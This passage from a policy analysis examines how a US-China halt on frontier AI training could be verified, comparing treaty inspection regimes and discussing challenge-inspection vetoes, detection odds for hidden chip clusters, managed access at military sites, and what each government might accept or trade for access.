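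Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Sales of other advanced chips would need authorization, and the draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometer or newer process as advanced. A country that stayed out could still rent chips inside a member state, where inspectors would monitor them, though the draft's commentary says members could cut off that access too. These rules would not remove chips that a nonmember already had. If Malaysia stayed out, for example, it could keep its existing data centers, and inspectors would have no right to enter them.

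Joining wouldn't give Malaysia much influence. Countries outside the Executive Council could take part in its discussions only by invitation. They would open their data centers under rules that two foreign governments could change.

Taiwan's position is even harder because a halt must cover TSMC's factories, but Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory. Taipei would certainly object if China listed Taiwanese sites in its own register, and Beijing would probably object if Taiwan submitted a register as a separate member.

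Under the MIRI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, Taiwan would declare itself bound and accept inspections without signing, an approach modeled on its nuclear arrangement with the IAEA. Beijing isn't a party to that arrangement, but it would help run the MIRI agreement and could veto the technical body's decisions.

The draft would also have to exempt Taiwan from its own trade rules. As a nonmember, Taiwan would face the presumption against buying chipmaking equipment, so TSMC could have trouble replacing its machines. If the draft treated Taiwan as a member, any purchase would still need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The council could also cap how many AI chips TSMC made, and Taiwan would have no vote.

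## Are declared sites enough, or must inspectors be able to go anywhere?

Monitoring declared sites can't reveal chips that are missing from the register, and a country could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within a year using about 80 hidden H100-equivalents. So inspectors also need some right to visit places where the other country says it has no AI chips. Several treaties grant such a right, but with very different restrictions.

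### How existing treaties do it

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed inspections only at listed bases and facilities. Each country could make 18 inspections a year without needing approval, and its inspectors named the base only after they had landed. They could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads first.

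The IAEA's Additional Protocol reaches further. In countries that accept it in full, inspectors can ask to see any part of a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere. (The American and Chinese versions, as earlier sections explained, are much weaker.)

The nuclear test-ban treaty would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometers around a suspicious event, whether or not the host had declared anything there. But each search would need 30 votes in the treaty's council, a threshold China and the United States settled on in 1996. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

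| Agreement | Where inspectors can go | Whose approval they need | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (expired) | Declared bases and facilities | Nobody's | 18 inspections a year |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites and some other places | Nobody's, once the country has accepted the protocol | The host can protect sensitive information |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | The area around a suspicious event | 30 of 51 council members | 130 days at most |
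| Chemical Weapons Convention | Anywhere | Nobody's, but three quarters of the council can stop them | 84 hours on site |
| MIRI draft (proposal) | Any suspected site | Every council member's | 20 inspections a year in each country |

### The chemical weapons timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The requesting member has to supply the information behind its suspicion. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

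Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the convention's negotiators, explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that suspected violations need quick decisions, and that requiring consensus in this council could easily block them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable:

1. The host learns which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they reach the country. No citizen of the accusing or the accused country can be on the team.
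2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours, the host brings the team to the edge of the site. If they disagree about where the edge runs, they have up to 72 hours to settle it.
4. Within 108 hours, the host lets the team in.
5. The team has 84 hours inside, unless the host agrees to more.

The host can therefore take almost five days after the 12 hours' notice to let inspectors in. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

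For roughly the first day, nobody has to record what leaves the site. A cluster of 1,600 H100s is about 200 eight-chip servers, which a few trucks could take away overnight. Even after inspectors arrive, they can't search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could carry out a model's weights on a disk. Chemical weapons leave residues that are hard to clean up. An emptied data center would still have its power and cooling equipment, but these would not reveal what the missing chips had computed.

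A halt would need a faster procedure, and the MIRI draft has one. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until it does, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

### Why nobody has requested one

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, though members have often suspected others of violating it. Cuba, for instance, has accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantanamo Bay.

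In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead and questions the choice of one of the targets.

States do not request inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 comparison of treaty inspections by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the Alva Myrdal Centre. Syria, which Russia supported, fits this explanation. Members also had gentler options than inspection. Trapp reports that before the Syrian war, the convention's organisation handled lapses well through informal questions, technical help and deadlines.

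The United States and China would probably be less reluctant to request inspections. Neither needs a more powerful state's backing, and Washington has already publicly accused Beijing of a secret nuclear test. Under a halt, they might request too many inspections, particularly if the accuser learned something useful from each one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings from monitoring systems to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would work well at declared sites, which have sensors, but it would do little to find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips in an unmonitored building unless its electricity use revealed it.

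### Who should inspect?

The same comparison covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members use an international organisation's inspectors almost half the time, since hundreds of governments can't easily arrange to inspect one another. Those organisations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments do.

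Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should rely mainly on continuous monitoring by a new international body, with site visits as a backstop. Their work came out of a two-day research event, and their figures show how often negotiators chose a method, not how well it worked. Their data may also have gaps, because they report that clauses protecting national technical means appear only in two-country treaties, while Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has many members.

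A halt would need both national and international inspectors. It would begin with the US and China, which would each want to inspect the other directly, and it would have to expand to countries that can't all inspect each other. The MIRI draft combines the two by having its technical body coordinate the inspections while both the accusing and the accused country approve the team.

Staffing would be difficult either way. If applied here, the Chemical Weapons Convention's nationality rule would exclude Americans and Chinese from the inspections that matter most, even though the two countries have most of the people who build frontier AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

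### Could a country veto its own inspection?

The MIRI draft would let the United States or China block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Article V lets parties "conduct challenge inspections as described in Article X", but Article X requires the Executive Council to approve each one by consensus. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and the draft has no rule that a member must stand aside when its own territory is in question. If Washington asked to inspect a warehouse in Guizhou, Beijing could block the inspection by voting no.

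Malaysia or France could not veto an inspection, so the draft exposes every member to challenge inspections except the United States and China, the two whose compliance matters most. Either of those two could also protect a friendly state by vetoing an inspection there, which recreates the patron problem that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe.

This is probably an oversight, because Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" of their agreement and say they modeled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which doesn't let the accused country vote.

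A government whose request had failed would find most of the draft's other routes blocked too:

- It could demand an explanation, which the accused must give within five days. If the answer didn't satisfy it, it could take the dispute to the same council.
- It could ask the council to find a violation and call for sanctions, but the accused could veto that as well.
- It could impose its own sanctions, or appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.
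- It could take "protective actions" under Article XII, which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

The last of these doesn't require the council's approval. The draft demands credible evidence and treats force as a last resort, and the council reviews each action, but the attacker could veto any finding against it. On paper, it would be easier for Washington to bomb the warehouse than to inspect it. This is dangerous because an inspection might show that the warehouse contains nothing prohibited.

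A council of two couldn't exclude both sides from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because nobody would be left to vote. Delegating the decision to the technical body wouldn't work either, since the draft lets each member veto that body's decisions. Negotiators could add several neutral members to the council, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which countries were neutral.

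A simpler solution is to exclude only the accused from the decision. The accuser would then decide alone, as it did under New START, and the yearly quota would stop it from abusing that power. The two governments should settle this before signing, because later amendments would need the consensus of the same council.

The accused government could still obstruct an inspection by rejecting every proposed inspector. The draft asks the technical body to keep lists of approved inspectors. These lists would prevent such obstruction if both governments had to accept enough names in advance and couldn't withdraw them once either requested an inspection.

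### What 20 inspections can find

Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for finding clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, and somewhat useful for clusters of 16. Racks and cooling equipment are obvious once inspectors are inside a data center, but inspectors first have to choose the right building.

Suppose China has one hidden site, and American analysts have a list of 200 buildings that might contain it. If inspectors visit 20 of them at random in a year, they have a 10 percent chance of reaching the right one. If intelligence narrows the list to 40, the same 20 visits give them a 50 percent chance. Without that intelligence, inspectors would need 100 visits to do as well.

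| Buildings on the list | Chance of a visit within a year | Chance of a visit within 290 days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 20% | 16% |
| 40 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 79% |

The last column assumes that inspectors spread their visits evenly over the year. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. It would need only three days for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and the chance of a visit before that run ended is below 1 percent, even with a list of 20.

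All these figures assume the hidden site is on the list. If there is a 30 percent chance the analysts missed it, the 50 percent chance of finding it falls to 35 percent. A cheater would try to stay off the list, and Wasil and colleagues suggest ways to do so, such as putting the data center inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a large body of water. The owner might also move the chips. If the chips stay put and the inspectors never visit the same building twice, the 10 percent annual chance adds up to 50 percent over five years. If the chips move to another building on the list at random each year, the five-year chance is 41 percent.

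This method would not work for small clusters. If the list contained 10,000 buildings, 20 inspections would cover 0.2 percent of them. Challenge inspections are therefore most useful for medium-sized sites already under suspicion because of satellite data or informants' reports.

Equal quotas might also be unfair. If American intelligence could narrow its list to 40 buildings while Chinese intelligence could only narrow its list to 100, 20 inspections each would give Washington a 50 percent chance of visiting the right building and Beijing a 20 percent chance. Beijing would need 50 inspections to match Washington's odds. It could reasonably ask for more visits than it granted, though Washington would be unlikely to agree.

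### Managed access at a military computing center

Managed access rules let the host hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Suppose an army runs a computing center with 200 racks of equipment. It says the center simulates weapons on ordinary processors and has no AI chips. The other country suspects otherwise and gets an inspection. Under rules like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, adapted for computers, the visit might go as follows.

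| Stage | What inspectors may see or measure | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the building | Power lines, cooling equipment, electricity use | The most AI chips the site could run |
| Briefing | A map of the site, with the secret areas marked | Where they will need other evidence |
| Computer hall | The racks, with screens off and labels covered | Whether any rack looks built for AI chips |
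| Open racks | The type and number of chips | Whether the site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents |
| Use of any AI chips | Power readings, or proofs that hide the data | Whether the chips did only permitted work, if the methods are reliable |
| Report | The findings and how far the host cooperated | A violation, no violation or an open question |

The outside measurements might make entry unnecessary. Each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt, so a building with a 15-kilowatt supply couldn't run a cluster above the draft's limit of 16. Most military computing centers use far more power. A two-megawatt site could in theory hold about 2,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would have to go in.

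The chemical weapons rules for what inspectors can see inside a site would need changing. They let a host cover its computers and log them off, which is fine when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but inspectors checking an AI halt would need to see the computers. The host could still hide its screens, the names of its projects and perhaps the cables between machines, but not the type of chip in each rack.

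Chemical weapons inspectors can also accept a random selection of buildings or rooms instead of seeing everything. Suppose the army lets inspectors choose 20 of the 200 racks at random. If 20 racks contain AI chips, the inspectors have an 89 percent chance of opening at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 10 percent.

Even a single rack would matter. Nvidia sells one with 72 chips, each worth about two and a half H100s, and its 180 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months. Inspectors would therefore have to look into every rack, or measure the power each one draws and open those that draw a lot. 84 hours should be enough to open 200 doors.

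If inspectors found no AI chips, they could report that the army's account of the site was true that day. They would learn little about the army's weapons, although a skilled inspector might infer something from the number and type of ordinary processors.

If inspectors found AI chips above the limit at a site the army hadn't declared, that would be a violation regardless of what the chips had been computing. A declared military site is harder to verify because the army would admit to having AI chips but claim that it used them only to run old models. Wasil and colleagues think an inspection could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept a log of their activity, which today's chips don't do reliably. The memory wipes described earlier could limit future training, but they would destroy any evidence of past training.

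### Quotas, refusals and exemptions

A yearly quota on inspections lets the host know in advance the most it will have to reveal. Without a quota, a government could use verification as a pretext for sending inspectors to one sensitive site after another. A quota also makes the accuser choose sites carefully, because a wasted visit still counts against it.

The drawback is that the host also knows how many inspections are left. If the United States used all 20 by June, China would know that none could follow until January. American officials would have to keep a few in reserve, so they would rarely get the full benefit of 20. A cheating host might also send trucks and cooling equipment to innocent buildings so that inspectors waste visits on them. Negotiating the number could hold up a treaty, as it did in the test-ban talks of 1963.

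Negotiators could avoid some of this by letting a country carry unused inspections into the next year, or by not counting a visit toward the quota if it uncovered a violation. I think a quota is still the best of the restrictions, because it limits how much inspectors learn, and a cheater can't use it to work out which places are safe from inspection.

Both governments would also want a right to refuse access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host withhold it to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. A host that gives inspectors less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve their suspicion another way. It might partly lift a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

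Refusals would be hard to interpret. Suppose the hidden site is one of 40 suspected buildings, and the host refuses entry there and at four other buildings that hold unrelated secrets. Each refused building then has a one in five chance of being the hidden site, up from one in 40. That is a good reason to investigate but not to launch an airstrike. If the host could show by other means that three of those four buildings were not the site, the chance for each of the remaining two would rise to one in two.

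A right of refusal is tolerable because the host must offer other proof. But the convention doesn't define a reasonable effort, and a host could spend months offering evidence that is almost sufficient. A halt would need a deadline for satisfying inspectors and an automatic consequence for missing it. The MIRI draft already requires chips at declared sites to be turned off if nobody can verify them, and the same rule could apply to a suspected site. If the host wouldn't let inspectors in and couldn't satisfy them otherwise within, say, three days, it would have to cut the building's power and let them confirm from outside that it stayed off. An army would more readily cut power to a disputed warehouse than to its main command center, so it might choose to let inspectors into the command center instead.

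Exempting military sites would be much worse, because a cheater could put the chips there. The exemption would, however, protect the most secrets and be the easiest rule to negotiate, since both governments have insisted on something similar for nuclear weapons.

A narrower exemption might let armies bar inspectors from any building whose power supply was too small to run a forbidden cluster, as long as the other side could measure that supply. This would protect offices and small communications rooms, but not the large military computing centers that generals would care about most.

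The MIRI draft offers a milder alternative, lighter checks at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that some countries might consider unequal checks unfair. Until automatic monitoring works against a state determined to cheat, lighter checks would also provide weaker evidence about military sites, where the other side would most expect to find a covert program.

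## Which verification package could each side accept?

Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up the easiest part of a verification system, a channel for reporting AI incidents. If the technology improves, they might also accept filtered checks at declared sites and a few challenge inspections. Neither would accept the full MIRI regime today, even though inspectors could begin much of its work before the filtered checks are ready.

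### What each government would insist on

Neither government has published terms for verifying a halt. Most of the terms below are inferences from how the two governments have handled other weapons and earlier disputes over AI chips.

| Government | Likely term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Needs to find a violation while it can still respond | Inference from its nuclear standard |
| United States | Needs access to suspected sites that China hasn't declared | Inference from its fear of a covert program |
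| United States | Refuses compulsory inspection of weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies | Inference from its nuclear and chemical weapons laws |
| United States | Refuses to sell China the most advanced AI chips | Stated policy |
| China | Needs an equal say over who gets inspected, and on what evidence | Inference from the test-ban talks |
| China | Needs protection against spying, and against sanctions based on inspections | Official position on spying in nuclear inspections; inference on sanctions |
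| China | Refuses monitoring devices under American control | Inference from the H20 dispute |
| China | Refuses an equal freeze that keeps it behind | Inference from its position on nuclear arsenals |

Bessent restated the policy on chip sales after the Shenzhen summit, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Some of these terms conflict. Washington wants to inspect suspicious Chinese sites but would keep inspectors out of its own laboratories, and Beijing would ask for the same exemption. If both governments held to every term, no package would satisfy them. They are most likely to relax the terms that better equipment could meet, such as Beijing's objection to American devices.

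Both governments say they want relations based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The White House used those words in the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun applied them to the AI dialogue in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments would probably disagree about what is fair, for example whether each country should get the same number of inspections.

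Guo also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft's two-member council. Beijing might make an exception, though, for a body where it held a veto.

### Three packages compared

The table compares a minimal package, a middle one and the MIRI draft's full regime. Nobody has proposed the first two in exactly this form. For illustration, the middle package assumes a training limit of 10^26 FLOP, declaration of every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and six challenge inspections a year in each country.

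| | Minimal | Middle | Full MIRI regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Declarations, national technical means, incident notices | Filtered chip-use checks on jointly trusted devices, chip accounting, six challenge inspections under managed access | Resident inspectors, nearly all AI chips at declared sites, research controls, 20 challenge inspections |
| Banned run at a declared site | Likely to go unnoticed unless somebody talks | Checks would expose it within days, if the devices work | Inspectors could stop it, and chips they can't check stay off |
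| Hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Satellites might reveal it during construction | The same, plus a 15% yearly chance of a visit if 40 buildings are under suspicion | The same, but with a 50% chance, unless the host vetoes the visit |
| Secrets at risk | Few beyond what each government chooses to tell | Chip numbers and locations, some factory data | Also training code, methods and the daily work of laboratories |
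| Likely objectors | American sceptics; Beijing, because Washington has better intelligence | Armed forces, intelligence agencies, chipmakers | The same groups, plus AI companies and researchers |
| Missing parts | A definition of an incident, domestic reporting rules | Tested devices, secure computers, a private way to balance factory accounts | Several annexes, a way to inspect a council member that objects |

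The minimal package is the only one that both governments could plausibly accept now. Bessent says the incident channel will let either side promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Triolo told VOA that he expects one trigger for a warning to be an autonomous AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, who also spoke to VOA, would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

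A secret training run would not set off any of these triggers. A halt with only this package would depend on intelligence agencies, which might find a large new site but would struggle to learn what a known data center was doing.

The middle package would be much better at catching violations in known data centers. By Epoch AI's figures, China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, which together could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours. If inspectors checked 300 random pieces of the country's declared work each day, they would expect to hit such a run more than 400 times. Spreading the run over a year wouldn't help the cheater, because the extra days of checks would offset its smaller share of each day's work. Inspectors would still have a 95 percent chance of hitting it within three days.

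A run of 10^24 FLOP would be harder to catch. Inspectors would expect about four hits and would miss it altogether about 1 percent of the time. If each check recognized a false record only half the time, they would miss it about 11 percent of the time. (These figures assume that the logs cover every chip at the declared sites.)

Hidden sites are the package's main weakness, so the package needs a fairly high training limit. To exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a cheater would have to hide about 8,000 H100-equivalents, and intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of finding them.

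That advantage might not last. If training became three times as efficient each year, in four years roughly 100 H100-equivalents would be enough. The middle package therefore suits a halt of a year or two better than one lasting decades.

Washington might accept the package if a host that refused entry to a military site had to offer other proof or cut the site's power. Beijing might accept it if Chinese engineers helped build the devices and inspectors never saw Chinese factories' yields. But the devices aren't ready. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to develop or build network taps, power sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can secure.

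The full regime depends less on new devices because people can do much of the work, but it requires far more of both governments. Besides resident inspectors at data centers, Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors inside some organizations, including former AI research companies, so a Chinese auditor might work at OpenAI and an American one at DeepSeek. The technical body could also demand a copy of any model trained in a monitored run. Under one article of the draft, parties won't get access to each other's models, but under another, the body passes everything it receives to both governments. American companies would want negotiators to resolve that contradiction before anyone signed.

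To leave the agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and, under foreign supervision, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For the United States, that would mean dismantling much of its AI industry while Chinese officials watched. The clause is meant to stop a country from building up its chip supply under the agreement and then leaving with it. But the clause might deter a government that took it seriously from signing, and a government could also sign without intending to comply and ignore the clause when it left.

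Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips as another way to discourage withdrawal. Beijing would be unlikely to agree to that, given the dispute over the H20.

### What would make them accept more?

Scher and colleagues think that what each side would accept depends on how much its leaders fear AI. They judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will. This makes some sense, because fear makes a halt more valuable without increasing the harm from revealing a factory's secrets. In the earlier example with invented numbers, doubling both the value of the halt and the harm from cheating would make even unrestricted inspection acceptable.

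Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that a shock can bring rivals together quickly. For AI, the shock might be a terrorist attack, a near miss or an experiment that clearly revealed a severe threat. The missile crisis supports only part of MIRI's argument, though. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a partial test ban, but they still couldn't agree on whether to allow three inspections or seven, so they chose a treaty that needed no inspectors.

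Leaders' fear would also have to be of superintelligence itself, because a leader who is mainly afraid of losing the race to build it has a reason to keep inspectors out.

Daley thinks the milder agreement described earlier, in which the two countries would warn each other of large training runs, is more plausible than a limit. He expects it to appeal to them if three things are true:

- Both expect development to continue.
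- Neither thinks a small, temporary lead would bring lasting dominance.
- Having to catch up in an emergency would cost more than secrecy is worth.

Trump's comment that "Whoever wins SI wins" suggests that he might reject the second of these.

A warning agreement could use much of the same equipment as the middle package. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. The checks would have to work quickly because, by Daley's reasoning, finding a training run after somebody has finished and copied the model doesn't count as a warning. The agreement would do little to reassure people who think the systems themselves are the danger, since it would let both countries build them.

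American sceptics don't think any package is worth signing. They expect Beijing to cheat and would rather deny it chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is less absolute. According to VOA, he said September's results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, but that talks could still help both governments understand the risks.

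Recent events fit McGuire's assessment best. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, but Washington tightened its rules on renting AI chips abroad in November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the countries' fragile truce. These events don't disprove MIRI's prediction, which is about what leaders would do if they changed their minds about the danger.

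### A halt in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their agreement, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
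2. Officials set up secure channels and exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems. The reports cover each system's purpose and hardware and the locations and capacities of data centers, but leave out weights and algorithms. Each country also tells the other before it starts a very large training run.
3. The governments negotiate the training ban, the chip register and the research limits while they test ways to check chip use.
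4. The full agreement takes effect.

In two later stages, the world would use the time to make superintelligence safe and then build it.

The two countries haven't followed this order. They have an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, but they seem not to have made the first stage's cyber pledge. They do have part of the declaration. In 2024 they reached an understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the broader promise that Bessent described in November.

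Chinese proposals also begin with modest steps, such as Xiao's shared methods for evaluating models and Liu's common language for AI risk. They stop well before the third stage of MIRI's plan, where inspections become a serious question.

The second stage's notice of large training runs is close to the agreement Daley favors. It would be useful practice, because each government could check the other's notices against its own intelligence. If Beijing announced a run at a site where satellites showed no activity, or failed to announce one that American intelligence knew about, Washington would learn something about Chinese honesty before it had given up anything important.

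A gradual approach also gives a cheat time to prepare. Annual reports would show each government which of its chips its rival could already see, and a government planning to cheat could hide the others before the register became compulsory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in declaring chip clusters gradually. They also argue against waiting in general, because AI chips will spread and governments may start building secret facilities. Both points support their recommendation to map chip clusters early.

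### Testing the equipment together

Engineers could start work on verification before diplomats agree on anything, as the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test-ban treaty. But Daley notes that the group worked within an established system of arms control, which AI lacks.

He suggests starting with unofficial exercises, or with separate national ones that follow the same plan. Laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend pilot programs with AI companies and contests to break the proposed devices.

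A first test might use a small cluster and a published model, such as one of DeepSeek's, so that no secret weights could leak. Chinese engineers would run the model and sometimes hide a training job among the ordinary work. American engineers would try to detect these jobs using only the permitted readings, and then the teams would swap roles. To measure leakage, the hosts could choose a harmless secret, such as the number of simulated customers, and see whether the inspectors could work it out.

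The tests would need many repetitions. If a method caught 59 hidden jobs in a row, the engineers could be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 95 percent of similar ones. That confidence wouldn't extend to tricks nobody had tried, and each country's intelligence service would have good reason to save its best tricks for later.

Daley also hopes that testing would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close. He wants the testers to decide in advance which kinds of cheating they will try, disclose who pays them, have others repeat the work and publish what remains uncertain. A panel that both governments trust could handle the most sensitive tests and release its conclusions without revealing how to evade verification. A senator or general who then demanded more access would have to point to a weakness that testing had shown.

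Slow testing could mean that the devices are ready just as counting chips stops being useful. If the technology took the five years that Harack and colleagues expect, and training efficiency kept tripling each year, sixteen H100s would by then need only three days to train a system that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Negotiators could avoid some of the delay by starting with human inspectors at a few commercial data centers and withdrawing them as the devices passed their tests.

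### What could be traded for access?

Washington's most obvious offer is access to American chips. Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors could verify how exported chips were used, checks might replace export bans on whole countries. American companies could then sell more chips, and the government could still keep them out of military projects.

However, chips are hard to take back once sold. Suppose Nvidia delivered 100,000 B200s, worth about 250,000 H100-equivalents, to monitored sites in China. If Beijing later expelled the inspectors, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 12 days.

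Rented computing would be safer for Washington because the supplier could cut it off. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department could license foreign data centers to serve more Chinese customers if inspectors monitored them. Beijing would probably value this, since its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times. But it would dislike depending on a service that Washington could stop, and the AI Overwatch Act would rule out the offer if Congress passed it in its current form.

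Washington could also offer further tariff cuts in return for inspections, which wouldn't give China any more AI chips. In September the two governments agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion worth of nonsensitive goods in each direction, The Korea Times reports. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls. But the present trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and Beijing would want a reward that lasted as long as the inspections.

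Beijing would probably also demand that inspectors' findings never lead to sanctions. Washington could extend the amnesty for smuggled chips, discussed earlier, to anything inspectors found at declared sites while the halt lasted. This would be a smaller concession than freezing all new chip controls, and Congress might accept it more easily.

Either side could also withdraw these benefits if the other committed a violation. Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. For a late declaration or a missing log, at least, these are more believable threats than the military strikes in the MIRI draft. They work best if the two sides trade in small steps, opening a few sites for a few licenses, so that neither government loses much if the other stops.

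Washington showed in the 2025 deal over the 50 percent ownership rule that it will trade export controls for something it wants. But it suspended the rule for only a year, and inspectors would remember what they saw in a chip factory for much longer.
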